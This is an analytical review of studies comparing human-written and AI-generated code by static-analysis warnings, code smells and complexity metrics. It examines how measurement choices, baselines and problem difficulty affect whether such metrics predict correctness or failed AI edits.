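Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, compared about 507,000 Python and Java functions from popular GitHub projects with versions written by ChatGPT (as of April 2023), DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder. The models worked from each function's written description. Their versions were about half as long as the originals, simpler, and more repetitive in vocabulary. In Python, average cyclomatic complexity was 3.97 for the human functions and between 1.84 and 2.47 for the models' versions. But Semgrep flagged more of the generated functions. In Java, it flagged 3% of the human functions and between 6% and 20% of the models'. Its warning for command injection, where an attacker slips operating-system commands into a program, appeared 13,419 times in ChatGPT's Python and 2,243 times in the human Python.

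In *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?*, Molison, Moraes and colleagues (2025) used SonarQube to check Python solutions to puzzles from APPS, a programming benchmark with introductory, interview and competition levels. SonarQube reported far fewer bugs in GPT-4o's solutions than in the human ones. But on competition puzzles, GPT-4o's solutions from a plain prompt had about one and a half times as many smells rated "critical" as the human solutions, though fewer smells in total.

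Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2025), in *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code*, found more smells in generated code. They gave four models from 2021 to 2023 the same 1,000 Java tasks, half from textbooks and half from Stack Overflow. The generated programs averaged 31.7 smells each, 63% more than the reference solutions, which averaged 19.4.

### Counting per function or per line

Cotroneo and colleagues counted warnings per function, which favors whoever writes shorter functions. Dividing their totals by the average function length gives rough rates per 1,000 lines.

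| Warnings from general-purpose checkers | Human | ChatGPT | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, per function | 1.50 | 0.65 | 1.12 | 2.02 |
| Python, per 1,000 lines | 118 | 94 | 217 | 451 |
| Java, per function | 0.91 | 0.73 | 1.09 | 0.56 |
| Java, per 1,000 lines | 68 | 86 | 163 | 90 |

In Java, Qwen's code had the fewest warnings per function but about a third more per line than the human code. Code from all three models had more warnings per line than the human code.

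In Python, ChatGPT's code had fewer warnings than the human code on both measures, but this depends on a single rule. The checker Pylint warns when code outside a class uses a member whose name starts with an underscore, which by convention marks the member as internal. Developers of large projects often break this rule on purpose, and it accounts for 47% of the warnings in the human Python. Without it, both rates fall, and ChatGPT's code has more warnings per 1,000 lines (91) than the human code (63).

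Counting warnings per line isn't always fairer, because it penalizes a model that does the same job in fewer lines. Cotroneo and colleagues ran none of the code, so they couldn't tell whether the shorter versions did the same job. Some clearly didn't, since DeepSeek-Coder gave an empty answer to 19,612 of the Python tasks, and an empty answer triggers no warnings.

Length also explains most of the difference in complexity. The human Python has about 23 decision points per 100 lines and the models' Python has 19 to 21, so the generated functions score much lower mainly because they are short. The gap per line is wider in Java, where the human code has 19 decision points per 100 lines and the models' code has 12 to 16.

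The amount of code changed also affects comparisons between coding agents. Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, ran SonarQube on the code before and after 1,210 merged bug-fix pull requests by five agents. Cursor's pull requests added 8.3 issues on average and OpenAI Codex's added 0.5, but a single pull request contributed 233 of Cursor's 331 issues. The agents that added more issues had mostly changed more code. When Cynthia and colleagues divided the issues by churn, the differences between agents were no longer statistically significant, although Cursor's rate still looked somewhat higher.

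### What counts as a "bug"

In these studies, a "bug" reported by SonarQube is a violation of a rule that Sonar classifies under reliability, not an observed failure. Likewise, Cotroneo and colleagues call a function "defective" if Pylint or PMD gives at least one warning about it, even if the function works perfectly.

Molison and colleagues' results show how much the two meanings can differ. They prompted GPT-4o either with a puzzle alone or with the puzzle and human solutions to it, and also fine-tuned a version of the model on 240 puzzles. They ran 15 programs from each group against the test cases in the puzzle descriptions. The bug counts below are reconstructed from their percentages.

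| | Human | GPT-4o, puzzle only | GPT-4o, with human solutions | GPT-4o, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported by SonarQube | 427 | 20 | 18 | 34 |
| Programs that passed every test, out of 15 | 15 | 8 | 13 | 7 |

The human code had 86% of the reported bugs and no observed failures. The fine-tuned model failed most often, although Molison and colleagues rated its code the cleanest overall because it had few serious smells.

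Neither row fairly compares human and machine ability. The bug counts depend on how much code each group contained, and APPS supplies several human solutions per puzzle, while the fine-tuned model answered only 480 puzzles. Fifteen programs is a small sample, and the human solutions were likely to pass because they came from programming sites where people post answers that work. Still, using the SonarQube counts to predict which group failed more often would have given the wrong answer.

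The same caution applies to the severity labels. As an example of a "critical" issue, Molison and colleagues cite a human solution that imports everything from a Python library but never uses it. The unused import is untidy, but the program runs correctly.

Paul and colleagues tested every program they collected, using test cases generated from both the model's code and the reference solution. Falcon's programs had the fewest smells and the lowest success rate, at 47%. The table compares the average number of smells in each model's correct and incorrect programs.

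| | Correct programs | Incorrect programs |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 31.3 | 32.9 |
| Codex | 35.6 | 36.4 |
| Gemini Pro | 30.6 | 33.9 |
| Falcon | 32.1 | 23.7 |

For ChatGPT and Codex, the differences in smell count between correct and incorrect programs are small enough to be chance. Gemini Pro's incorrect programs had 11% more smells than its correct ones, and Falcon's had 26% fewer. Program length could explain some of these differences, since a program that stops halfway has fewer lines that could contain smells. The total smell count was at best a weak sign of error in these programs.

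### Which rules the tool applies

Most of the 63% increase that Paul and colleagues report comes from indentation. They found about 11 indentation violations per reference solution and 21 per generated program, and this difference accounts for 78% of the gap. An indentation rule can flag line after line, so one formatting habit may produce dozens of smells in a file. Without indentation violations, the increase is 32%.

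Another smell in the study, "unutilized abstraction" (a class that no other code uses), looks like an artifact. It appeared about once per generated program and never in the 1,000 reference solutions, although more than 90% of the tasks need only one class. This seems more likely to come from how the programs were packaged for the tool than from how they were designed. Excluding this smell as well leaves an increase of about 20%, still not adjusted for length. The remaining increase includes unexplained numeric constants, missing comments and overlong lines, which may make code harder to maintain but are weak evidence of whether it works.

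The choice of tool can even change which group looks worse. In *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?*, Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2026) examined patches that passed the tests of SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. They counted a patch as a regression if it increased the number of CodeQL findings or, in a separate measure, lowered the code's CodeScene maintainability score. By the CodeQL measure, 50.5% of the human developers' patches were regressions, compared with 5.3% to 14.8% of the models' patches, depending on the model. By the CodeScene measure, the developers' rate was 19.6%, within the models' range of 15.8% to 26.3%.

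The mix of rules also affects the kinds of warning a study finds. In Cynthia and colleagues' data, 89% of the issues are code smells. A much larger study of AI-authored commits, which used different tools, found almost exactly the same share. General-purpose checkers have many more rules about maintainability than about errors, so smells would probably make up most of the warnings whoever wrote the code, though the share may also reflect how agents write.

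### Which human code the study uses

Each study also chose a different kind of human code. APPS solutions only have to pass a puzzle's tests, so the people who wrote them had little reason to keep them tidy. Highly rated Stack Overflow answers and textbook answers are meant to be read, so they are probably tidier than ordinary code. These choices partly explain both GPT-4o's low bug counts and the older models' high smell counts.

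Cotroneo and colleagues used production code, but their comparison has a different flaw. The human functions belonged to projects and could rely on the code around them, while the models wrote theirs in isolation. This affects which rules fire. Two of the models received the function's signature along with its description, so their versions had to accept every argument in the original, even those they didn't use. Unused arguments account for 37% of Qwen's Python warnings and 35% of DeepSeek's. An agent working inside the repository could see what each argument was for and might trigger this warning less often.

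*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the best-matched human baseline. It matches 19,816 files whose comments credit an AI tool with writing code to 36,467 human-written files from the same repositories, in the same languages and of similar size where possible. The table gives some of the results.

| | Machine-written | Human |
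|---|---|---|
| Average cyclomatic complexity per function | 2.62 | 2.47 |
| CodeQL alerts per 1,000 lines | 12.81 | 11.58 |
| Alerts classed as errors | 0.840 | 0.846 |
| Critical security alerts | 0.042 | 0.052 |
| High-risk security alerts | 0.934 | 0.464 |
| Medium-risk security alerts | 0.282 | 0.182 |

The large gap in complexity that Cotroneo and colleagues found does not appear here. The generated functions are longer than the human ones, at 122 tokens (words and symbols of code) compared with 95. The results probably differ because the tasks did. A model given a one-sentence description writes a short function, while developers who use a model inside a project ask for more and keep what suits them. The type of task therefore seems to affect complexity more than whether a person or a model wrote the code.

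Machine-written code also had more security warnings than human code in real projects, at least for high- and medium-risk alerts. An alert doesn't prove that code is exploitable, but this result is harder to dismiss than the others because it appears with different tools, different settings and a closer human baseline. Molison and colleagues found no security vulnerabilities in any group, but they tested programming puzzles, which leave little room for insecure code.

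Mao and colleagues found in their own checks that 12 to 15 of every 100 files they had labeled as AI-generated were mislabeled. Some of the "human" files may also contain AI code that nobody credited. Both errors make the two groups look more alike than they are. The AI-labeled files also come only from developers who chose to credit the tool in a comment.

### What AI-authored commits add to a project

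In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) avoided some of these labeling problems by using only commits whose metadata names an AI assistant. They collected 302,579 such commits from 6,299 GitHub projects and ran linters and Semgrep on the code before and after each one. The commits introduced 484,366 issues, of which 89.3% were code smells, 6.0% correctness issues and 4.7% security issues. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 99 issues by hand and judged 85.9% to be real.

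Most of the commits (91%) introduced no issues, and the other 9% introduced about 17 each on average.

The same commits also removed 439,817 smells, slightly more than the 432,748 they added. This is weak evidence that assistants clean up code overall, because Liu and colleagues counted additions more strictly than removals. A new issue counted only if it was on a line that the commit had changed, while an old issue counted as fixed whenever it disappeared. That difference could easily account for a surplus of under 2%. The commits did, however, add about 1.5 security issues for every one they removed.

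Some of the correctness issues are real faults. More than 80% of them involve undefined variables or references. In one case, the coding agent Devin changed Firecrawl, a web-scraping library, so that a function passed an undefined variable, `cache`. Any call that reached that line would crash, and the maintainers took 42 days to fix it. A warning like this is far more useful to a reviewer than a smell, and a combined total hides that difference.

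Liu and colleagues then checked the latest version of each project and found that 22.7% of the 464,900 issues they could track were still present. The table shows survival by age.

| Time since the commit | Issues tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

The nearly flat pattern suggests that most issues that disappear do so early and the others stay, because removal at a steady rate would leave fewer of the old ones. But each row covers different commits, possibly from different projects and assistants, so the table can't show how any one group changed over time. Many issues may also have disappeared without anyone fixing them, because an issue counts as gone when someone deletes or rewrites the file.

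The number of surviving issues passed 100,000 in February 2026, mostly because AI-authored commits have multiplied so quickly. More than half of the tracked issues were under three months old. Liu and colleagues had no human baseline. They argue that a reliable set of purely human commits is hard to assemble because developers often use AI without leaving a trace. Without that baseline, it is unclear whether 22.7% is high. Amit, Ben Ezra and Feitelson found that developers also leave most smells in human code unfixed. A smell that survives for a year may never have caused any trouble.

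### Whether newer models trigger fewer warnings

Most of the controlled comparisons used older models, so newer ones might have different warning rates. Sun and colleagues tested this by comparing Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek R1 with DeepSeek V3.2. The first model in each pair dates from May 2025 and the second from the following winter. The newer models solved more tasks, but on tasks that both models in a pair solved, neither CodeQL nor CodeScene showed a significant difference between their patches.

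The study was too small to rule out a difference. CodeQL gave the same result for both Claude models on 66 of the 71 tasks they both solved. With only five tasks where the results differed, the test could not have reached significance even if all five had favored the newer model. The patches were also small, with a median of three changed lines for Opus 4.6 and six for Sonnet 4, so they were unlikely to trigger many warnings of any kind.

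When Sun and colleagues compared all the solutions from each model, they found a small but statistically significant difference in CodeQL results between model generations. The difference disappeared when they compared solutions to the same tasks, so it probably came from the newer models solving a different mix of problems. Studies that compare one year's agent with the next on whatever tasks each happened to work on can show a false difference for the same reason.

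The older data don't show a steady trend either. In Cotroneo and colleagues' study, code from Qwen2.5-Coder, the newer model, had three times as many warnings per function as ChatGPT's code in Python but fewer in Java. Model generation may explain some of the conflict between studies, but there is more evidence for the effects of task, baseline, tool and length.

### When a threshold stops fitting the code

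A change in typical scores matters even if the heuristic still ranks code correctly. Teams usually apply a metric with a fixed cut-off, such as McCabe's maximum of 10 for cyclomatic complexity. The cut-off suits the code it was tuned on. If machine-written code generally scores lower or higher than that code, the same cut-off will flag a different share of it.

Suppose a team has 1,000 human-written functions, 100 of them defective. It reviews the 100 functions with complexity scores above 10 and finds 30 of the defects. It then receives two batches of 1,000 generated functions, each also with 100 defects. In both batches, complexity ranks the functions as well as before, so the 100 highest-scoring functions again contain 30 defects. The only difference is that one model writes simpler code than people do and the other writes more complex code.

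| Functions scoring above 10 | Flagged | Defective among them | Precision | Recall | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human code | 100 | 30 | 30% | 30% | 3 |
| Simpler generated code | 20 | 8 | 40% | 8% | 4 |
| More complex generated code | 400 | 60 | 15% | 60% | 1.5 |

With the simpler code, the review queue shrinks to 20 functions and the team misses 92 of the 100 defects. This batch has as many defects as the human code, so the small number of flags is not a sign of quality. With the more complex code, the queue grows to 400 functions and most of the flags are false alarms. Complexity ranks functions equally well in all three batches, but a researcher who compared lift at the fixed cut-off would conclude that it had become a better predictor in one machine-written batch and a worse one in the other. Reviewing the 100 most complex functions in each batch, instead of those above the cut-off,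 would find 30 defects every time.

A shift like this is plausible for short generated functions, whose average complexity in Cotroneo and colleagues' Python data was 38% to 54% below the human average. It could also happen where the averages match, because a cut-off affects only the highest scores. Mao and colleagues found nearly equal average complexity in human and machine-written code, but the human scores were more spread out. The human code had a few extremely large and complex functions, while machine-written functions stayed closer to a moderate size. A cut-off meant to catch those extremes may rarely flag generated code.

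Mixed repositories are harder to handle. If the team puts the human functions and the simpler generated ones in one queue, the cut-off of 10 flags 100 human functions and 20 generated ones, even though both groups contain the same number of defects. The ranking is right within each group but wrong for the combined queue. Separate cut-offs would correct this, but the team would have to know which code a model wrote, and Liu and colleagues could identify AI-authored commits only where the tool had left its name.

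## Does complexity separate correct generated programs from incorrect ones?

Adjusting a complexity cut-off for machine-written code is worthwhile only if more complex programs are wrong more often. On programming benchmarks this relation is weak, and its direction depends on which model wrote the code. Part of the relation arises because harder problems lead to both longer programs and more failures. Complexity can also help predict which existing code an AI tool will break when editing it, but only slightly.

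### Comparing 53 metrics with a constant guess

Sepidband, Taherkhani and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Generation with Complexity Metrics*, tested whether complexity metrics predict if a generated program is correct. They had GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 solve Python problems from HumanEval, MBPP (short tasks, usually with a one-line description) and the interview-practice site LeetCode. GPT-4o and o3-mini also attempted BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of 148 more practical tasks that use software libraries. For each program they computed 53 metrics, including cyclomatic complexity, Halstead's measures, the maintainability index, line counts, nesting depth and the number of times each Python keyword appeared. They then trained a logistic regression on four fifths of the programs to predict from these metrics whether a program passed its tests, and evaluated it on the remaining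 fifth, in rotation.

Sepidband and colleagues interpret the regression's 92.1% accuracy on GPT-4o's HumanEval programs as a strong correlation between complexity and correctness. But GPT-4o solved 89% of these problems, so labeling every program correct would be 89% accurate. The table below compares these two accuracies for every model and benchmark. Each regression figure is the best result from up to five versions of the regression, which select metrics differently.

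| | Programs that passed | Accuracy of always guessing the commoner outcome | Accuracy of the best regression | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, GPT-4o | 89% | 89% | 92.1% | 3.1 |
| HumanEval, GPT-3.5 | 56% | 56% | 68.3% | 12.3 |
| HumanEval, Llama 3.1 | 68% | 68% | 71.4% | 3.4 |
| MBPP, GPT-4o | 68–70% | 68–70% | 74.0% | 4 to 6 |
| MBPP, GPT-3.5 | 67% | 67% | 64.5% | −2.5 |
| MBPP, Llama 3.1 | 55% | 55% | 66.2% | 11.2 |
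| LeetCode, GPT-4o | 91–92% | 91–92% | 89.7% | −1.3 to −2.3 |
| LeetCode, GPT-3.5 | 81% | 81% | 81.4% | 0.4 |
| LeetCode, Llama 3.1 | 66% | 66% | 69.3% | 3.3 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, GPT-4o | 28% | 72% | 72.2% | 0.2 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, o3-mini | 38% | 62% | 59.5% | −2.5 |

The metrics clearly beat the constant guess in two cases, GPT-3.5 on HumanEval and Llama 3.1 on MBPP. In five others they did about as well or slightly worse. In the rest they did better by three to six points. For GPT-4o on HumanEval, the gain was about five programs out of 164, which could be chance.

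Even the largest gain depends on the method used to select metrics for the regression. With all 53 metrics, the regression classified 56.6% of GPT-3.5's HumanEval programs correctly, hardly better than the constant guess. Three of the four methods for discarding weak metrics raised this to between 66% and 68%. With only about 130 programs to learn from, some of the 53 metrics will match the outcomes by chance. Sepidband and colleagues do not specify whether the selection step also used the programs held back for testing. If it did, the accuracies would be too high.

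Accuracy can also hide useful information. When 89% of programs pass, predicting that a program will fail improves accuracy only if its chance of failing is above 50%, or about 4.5 times the average (a lift of 4.5). A group of programs with a 40% failure rate, a lift of 3.6, would be well worth reviewing, but flagging it would lower accuracy. The zero gains therefore don't prove that complexity is useless for ranking these programs. Precision and recall for the failed programs would show whether it is, but the study reports only accuracy.

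### When failed programs are too simple

The direction of the relation between complexity and correctness varied between models. GPT-4o's and Llama 3.1's failed programs tended to be longer and more complex than their successful ones. GPT-3.5's failed programs were simpler than its successful ones on several metrics, perhaps because they left out something the task required. A reviewer who checked the most complex programs first might therefore find GPT-4o's faults faster than by checking in random order, but GPT-3.5's faults more slowly. The pattern also depended on the metric, since on HumanEval all three models' failed programs had deeper nesting and more comparisons than their successful ones.

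Sepidband and colleagues illustrate their case with a HumanEval task that asks for the even digits between two numbers. The answer can contain only 2, 4, 6 and 8, but GPT-4o returned every even number in the range. They compare the programs by Halstead effort, which is the volume defined earlier multiplied by a difficulty score:

E = V × (n₁ / 2) × (N₂ / n₂)

Here n₁ is the number of distinct operators, n₂ the number of distinct operands, and N₂ the total number of operands. The wrong program has an effort of 94.89, compared with 48.60 for a corrected version and 42.79 for the benchmark's own solution.

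The example is weaker evidence than those numbers make it seem. The wrong program is three lines shorter than the corrected one, and both have three decision points, so they have the same cyclomatic complexity. The wrong program's higher effort probably comes from its arithmetic check for even numbers. If the task had asked for even numbers instead of even digits, the same program would be correct and would still score 94.89.

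### Telling a model to change its complexity

Sepidband and colleagues also tried using complexity to repair failed programs. They tested each program with test cases written by GPT-4o. If a program failed, they told the model that its code was incorrect and asked for a new version with different values for the five metrics that had contributed most to the regression's predictions. They repeated this up to five times, then scored the final programs on the benchmark's own tests. For comparison, they ran the same loop without mentioning complexity.

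| | First attempt | After plain retries | After retries with complexity feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, GPT-3.5 | 56% | 63% | 76% |
| HumanEval, GPT-4o | 89% | 91% | 95% |
| MBPP, Llama 3.1 | 55% | 59% | 60% |
| LeetCode, GPT-3.5 | 81% | 82% | 85% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, GPT-4o | 28% | 31% | 34% |

Complexity feedback did at least as well as plain retrying in every comparison, and much better for GPT-3.5 on HumanEval. Adding the feedback to Reflexion, an agent that already learns from its failed attempts, also improved results. On BigCodeBench-Hard, Reflexion using o3-mini scored 48% with the feedback and 45% without it.

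However, the feedback did not help more where complexity predicted failure better. For Llama 3.1 on MBPP, where the metrics predicted well, the feedback added one point over plain retrying. For GPT-4o on BigCodeBench-Hard, where they predicted almost nothing, it added three. The wording of the prompt may explain this. The researchers asked for different metric values without specifying whether they should be higher or lower, which in effect meant asking for a different kind of program. They also ran the models with little randomness, so a plain retry would tend to return much the same code. A prompt that asked for a new approach, or named five irrelevant metrics, might have worked just as well. The experiment did not test such a prompt, so it cannot show that complexity was the reason the feedback helped.

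### How combining models can reverse the relation

*Beyond Functional Correctness* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) covers a far larger set of 65,663 Python programs, which 73 models wrote for LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competition problems rated easy, medium or hard. Across the whole collection, programs that passed were longer on average than programs that failed. Models with higher pass rates also generally wrote longer and more complex code. Taken at face value, these results reverse the classic heuristic and would suggest that reviewers should be suspicious of short programs.

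Huang and colleagues' results for individual models show a different pattern. The table shows the average number of source lines, excluding comments and blank lines, for six of the ten models they report in detail.

| | Medium, all programs | Medium, passing | Hard, all programs | Hard, passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 22.3 | 21.8 | 36.6 | 35.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.0 | 23.9 | 47.8 | 42.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.3 | 23.4 | 46.3 | 38.7 |
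| Claude Opus 4 | 18.9 | 18.1 | 30.2 | 27.3 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 25.5 | 24.7 | 45.3 | 45.9 |
| Mistral-Large | 19.2 | 18.1 | 25.7 | 32.3 |

On medium problems, all ten models' passing programs were shorter on average than their programs overall. On hard problems, this was true of eight models, while Grok-3-Mini's passing programs were longer by half a line and Mistral-Large's by more than six lines. On easy problems, the two averages were almost the same. The gap between passing and failing programs is larger than the gap in the table, because the table's averages for all programs include the passing ones. For instance, if half of Gemini's programs for hard problems passed, the failing ones would average about 54 lines, compared with 39 for the passing ones.

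Both results can be true. Suppose, for example, that a strong model and a weak one each write 100 programs for the same problems, and the strong one writes longer code.

| | Passing programs | Average length | Failing programs | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 80 | 40 lines | 20 | 50 lines |
| Weak model | 20 | 15 lines | 80 | 20 lines |
| Both together | 100 | 35 lines | 100 | 26 lines |

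Within each model, the passing programs are shorter than the failing ones. In the combined data they are longer, because most of them come from the model that writes long code. Length in the combined data therefore indicates which model probably wrote a program, and through that whether it is likely to work. A team that uses a single agent already knows which model wrote its code, so the first two rows are the relevant ones. A rule based on the bottom row would send that team's reviewers to the shorter programs, which are less likely to fail.

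This probably explains much, but perhaps not all, of the reversal in the LiveCodeBench data. The ten models in the detailed results are the best from each organization. Many of the other 63 may resemble Mistral-Large on hard problems, or GPT-3.5 in the earlier study, and fail with programs that are too short. Huang and colleagues suggest that some failed programs are incomplete. Mistral-Large's figure may be unstable because it solves few hard problems, which leaves few passing programs to average.

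Average complexity can't be compared in the same way. On easy problems, Claude Opus 4's average complexity drops from 8.16 for all programs to 3.54 for passing ones, while average length stays at 9.9 lines. Excluding some failed programs of ordinary length could hardly cut average complexity by more than half. The drop is largest for the models that wrote the fewest functions per program and slight for o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which wrote more. A likely explanation is that one average leaves out programs with no functions while the other counts their complexity as zero. If so, the drop comes from how the averages were calculated and is not evidence that correct programs are simpler.

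Across the whole collection, passing programs had a higher maintainability index than failing ones, even though they were longer and length lowers the index. Comments may be the reason, because Radon, the tool that computed the index, adds a bonus for them to the formula given earlier. On easy problems, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote programs of nearly the same length, but o3's averaged 3.6 comment lines and an index of 87, while DeepSeek-R1's averaged almost no comment lines and an index of 65. Passing programs could therefore score higher only because the better models write more comments.

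The relation also changed with the benchmark. When Huang and colleagues repeated the analysis on HumanEval with 29 of the models, the link between correctness and longer code was weaker, and the more accurate models tended to produce code with fewer warnings and higher maintainability scores.

### Hard tasks and complex answers

Even within one model and one difficulty level, a link between length and failure may come from differences between the problems. Some "hard" problems are harder than others, and the harder ones usually need longer solutions. Gemini's failed programs may be long because it failed on problems that require a lot of code, not because it wrote more code than necessary.

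In *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, Molzam Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025) gave 865 tasks from HumanEval, MBPP, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench-Hard to six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, and counted how many models failed each task. They measured the complexity of the benchmarks' reference solutions, which describes the task rather than the model's answer.

Complexity was clearly related to failure only on LiveCodeBench, where single metrics such as cyclomatic complexity, length and the number of function calls explained up to 32% of the variation in failures. On HumanEval and MBPP they explained almost none, but failures varied little there because all six models solved 113 of the 164 HumanEval tasks and 318 of the 378 MBPP tasks. The reference solutions for these two benchmarks are also short and simple, averaging under seven lines, compared with 30 for LiveCodeBench.

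For BigCodeBench-Hard, Molzam Sharifloo and colleagues report that length and nesting explained about 14% to 15% of the variation, with p-values of 0.07 to 0.09. These numbers are inconsistent, because an effect that large would be highly significant with 148 tasks. A correlation coefficient of 0.14 or 0.15 would give exactly those p-values, but the metrics would then explain only about 2% of the variation. The relation on this benchmark is probably weaker than reported.

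The researchers then inspected the 114 tasks that every model failed and sorted the causes of failure into four groups, with some tasks in more than one.

| Cause of failure | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Flawed or incomplete algorithm | 67 |
| Treating the task as a different, familiar problem | 45 |
| Wrong output format | 42 |
| Mishandled edge case | 29 |

Several of these causes can occur without making a program look complicated. One HumanEval task asks whether a string of square brackets contains a valid nested sequence. All six models mistook it for the standard problem of checking for balanced brackets and wrote the textbook solution. In a BigCodeBench task, every model converted the files in a folder but ignored its subfolders. A correct program would have been more complex because it needed that extra step. Overly strict tests also caused some of the failures.

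Researchers can separate the effect of the task from that of the answer by comparing several programs that one model wrote for the same problem. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) did this for predictors that use the model's confidence or internal activations instead of code metrics. They trained the predictors on programs in one language and applied them to programs in another. The predictors had an AUC of 0.67 to 0.81 across all problems (0.5 is chance), but only 0.58 to 0.64 among programs for the same problem.

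For Qwen3-Coder, one of the two models studied, a predictor that saw only the problem did about as well across problems as one that saw the finished program. In tests on the language used for training, their AUCs were 0.891 and 0.886, respectively. Most of the apparent ability to spot wrong programs therefore came from spotting hard problems. Complexity's apparent link to correctness could also mostly reflect problem difficulty. Huang and colleagues could have checked this, because the archive they used holds ten programs per model and problem, but they analysed only the first of each ten.

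A complexity metric can still help a reviewer with a queue of changes for different tasks by picking out the hard ones. It would be much less helpful for choosing between two solutions to the same task. It would also be a poor target for an agent to optimize, because simplifying a wrong answer doesn't make the problem easier.

### Does unhealthy code make AI edits fail?

Complexity may also matter in the code that a model has to read. In *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension* (2026), the functions that DeepSeek-Coder-V2 misunderstood had an average cyclomatic complexity of 7.42, compared with 3.84 for those it understood. But the misunderstood functions also had more than twice the Halstead volume, so length could account for much of the difference.

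Individual predictions are less impressive than those averages. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mächtle, Serr and colleagues (2026) gave models a program, an input and a possible output, and asked whether the output was right. They then used the most informative of about 300 static measures to predict which questions a model would get right. The average AUC was only 0.63, and the measures they selected most often were ones that tracked code length. A small language model trained on the raw code, input and output reached 0.86, so the questions do contain information that predicts a model's mistakes, but the usual metrics capture little of it.

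In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026), Borg, Tornhill and colleagues tested whether such difficulties lead to faulty edits. They used CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that CodeScene's software calculates from code smells. Borg and one other researcher on the paper work for CodeScene. The most common smells in their data were blocks of nested logic, high cyclomatic complexity and deep nesting, so the score largely reflected complexity.

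Borg and colleagues collected 5,000 working Python solutions to competition problems, half with a score of at least 9 ("healthy") and half below it. Each model had one attempt to refactor each program without changing its behaviour. The researchers then ran the original tests and counted the edit as broken if any test failed. Five medium-sized models edited all 5,000 programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the coding agent Claude Code, which ran on the same model, edited 1,000. The last column shows the lift when a score below 9 is used as a warning.

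| | Edits broken, healthy code | Edits broken, unhealthy code | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 19.3% | 27.9% | 1.18 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35.9% | 47.0% | 1.14 |
| GLM-4 | 39.9% | 50.0% | 1.11 |
| Gemma 3 | 44.3% | 59.4% | 1.15 |
| Granite 4 | 53.5% | 62.8% | 1.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.2% | 16.0% | 1.09 |
| Claude Code | 3.8% | 5.2% | 1.15 |

All five medium-sized models broke unhealthy code more often than healthy code, by 9 to 15 percentage points. The lifts look small partly because the warning flags half of the programs, which limits lift to 2. If only one program in ten were unhealthy, the same failure rates would give Qwen3-Coder a lift of about 1.4.

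The differences for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code were not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that code health stops mattering for stronger models. Claude Code's edits broke healthy code 27% less often than unhealthy code, which is within the 15% to 31% range for the medium-sized models. But Claude Code broke only 45 programs, 19 healthy and 26 unhealthy, which is too few to rule out chance. The 95% interval for its result runs from 59% fewer broken edits on healthy code to 31% more.

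Claude Code's low failure rate also partly reflects how little it changed. It mostly renamed variables and tidied the layout, and CodeHealth stayed the same in well over half of its successful edits. When prompted directly, Sonnet 4.5 made more substantial changes and raised CodeHealth without breaking the tests in 69% of unhealthy programs, compared with 25% for Claude Code. Comparisons of how often agents break code should therefore account for how much they try to change.

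CodeHealth was a poor predictor for individual programs. Borg and colleagues combined it with program length and perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is to a model) in small decision trees, which had AUCs of 0.54 to 0.57, barely better than chance. CodeHealth contributed more than length did, but the researchers had limited every program to between 60 and 120 lines to reduce the effect of size, which put length at a disadvantage. The study therefore can't show whether CodeHealth would beat a line count in an ordinary repository, where some files are a hundred times as long as others.

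A later study by some of the same researchers suggests that size still matters. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) had AI agents review and fix 465 agent-written pull requests. The agents used 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens for each extra point of CodeHealth, even though healthier code did not come in smaller pull requests. But the association disappeared after the researchers accounted for file size. They interpret larger files as the way poor code increases token use, which raises the question El Emam and Evanco argued about, whether size is a confounder or a mediator. The study measured token use and not whether the edits were correct. The researchers cite a 2025 study by Ramirez and Ekler that did look at success, using the maintainability index and SWE-bench Lite, and found correlations that varied between models.

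*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test on real projects. The researchers took issues from four repository benchmarks and removed the bodies of the functions that the fix would have to change. An agent rewrote those functions, and the researchers kept its version only if it restored the original behaviour, as measured by the tests, without also fixing the issue. The agent then tried to fix the issue twice, once starting from its own code and once from the original human code. They ran this experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5.

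The agents usually did worse when they built on agent-written code than on human code, with success rates up to 13.1 percentage points lower. In 454 cases only one of the two attempts succeeded, and in 64% of these it was the one that started from human code. Patel and colleagues used a regression to test whether differences between the two starting versions could explain which attempt succeeded. The odds ratios were 0.92 for cyclomatic complexity and 1.00 for cognitive complexity, and neither showed a detectable association. The intervals are wide (0.53 to 1.61 for cyclomatic complexity), and the regression included four closely related size and complexity measures, so it could have missed a modest effect.

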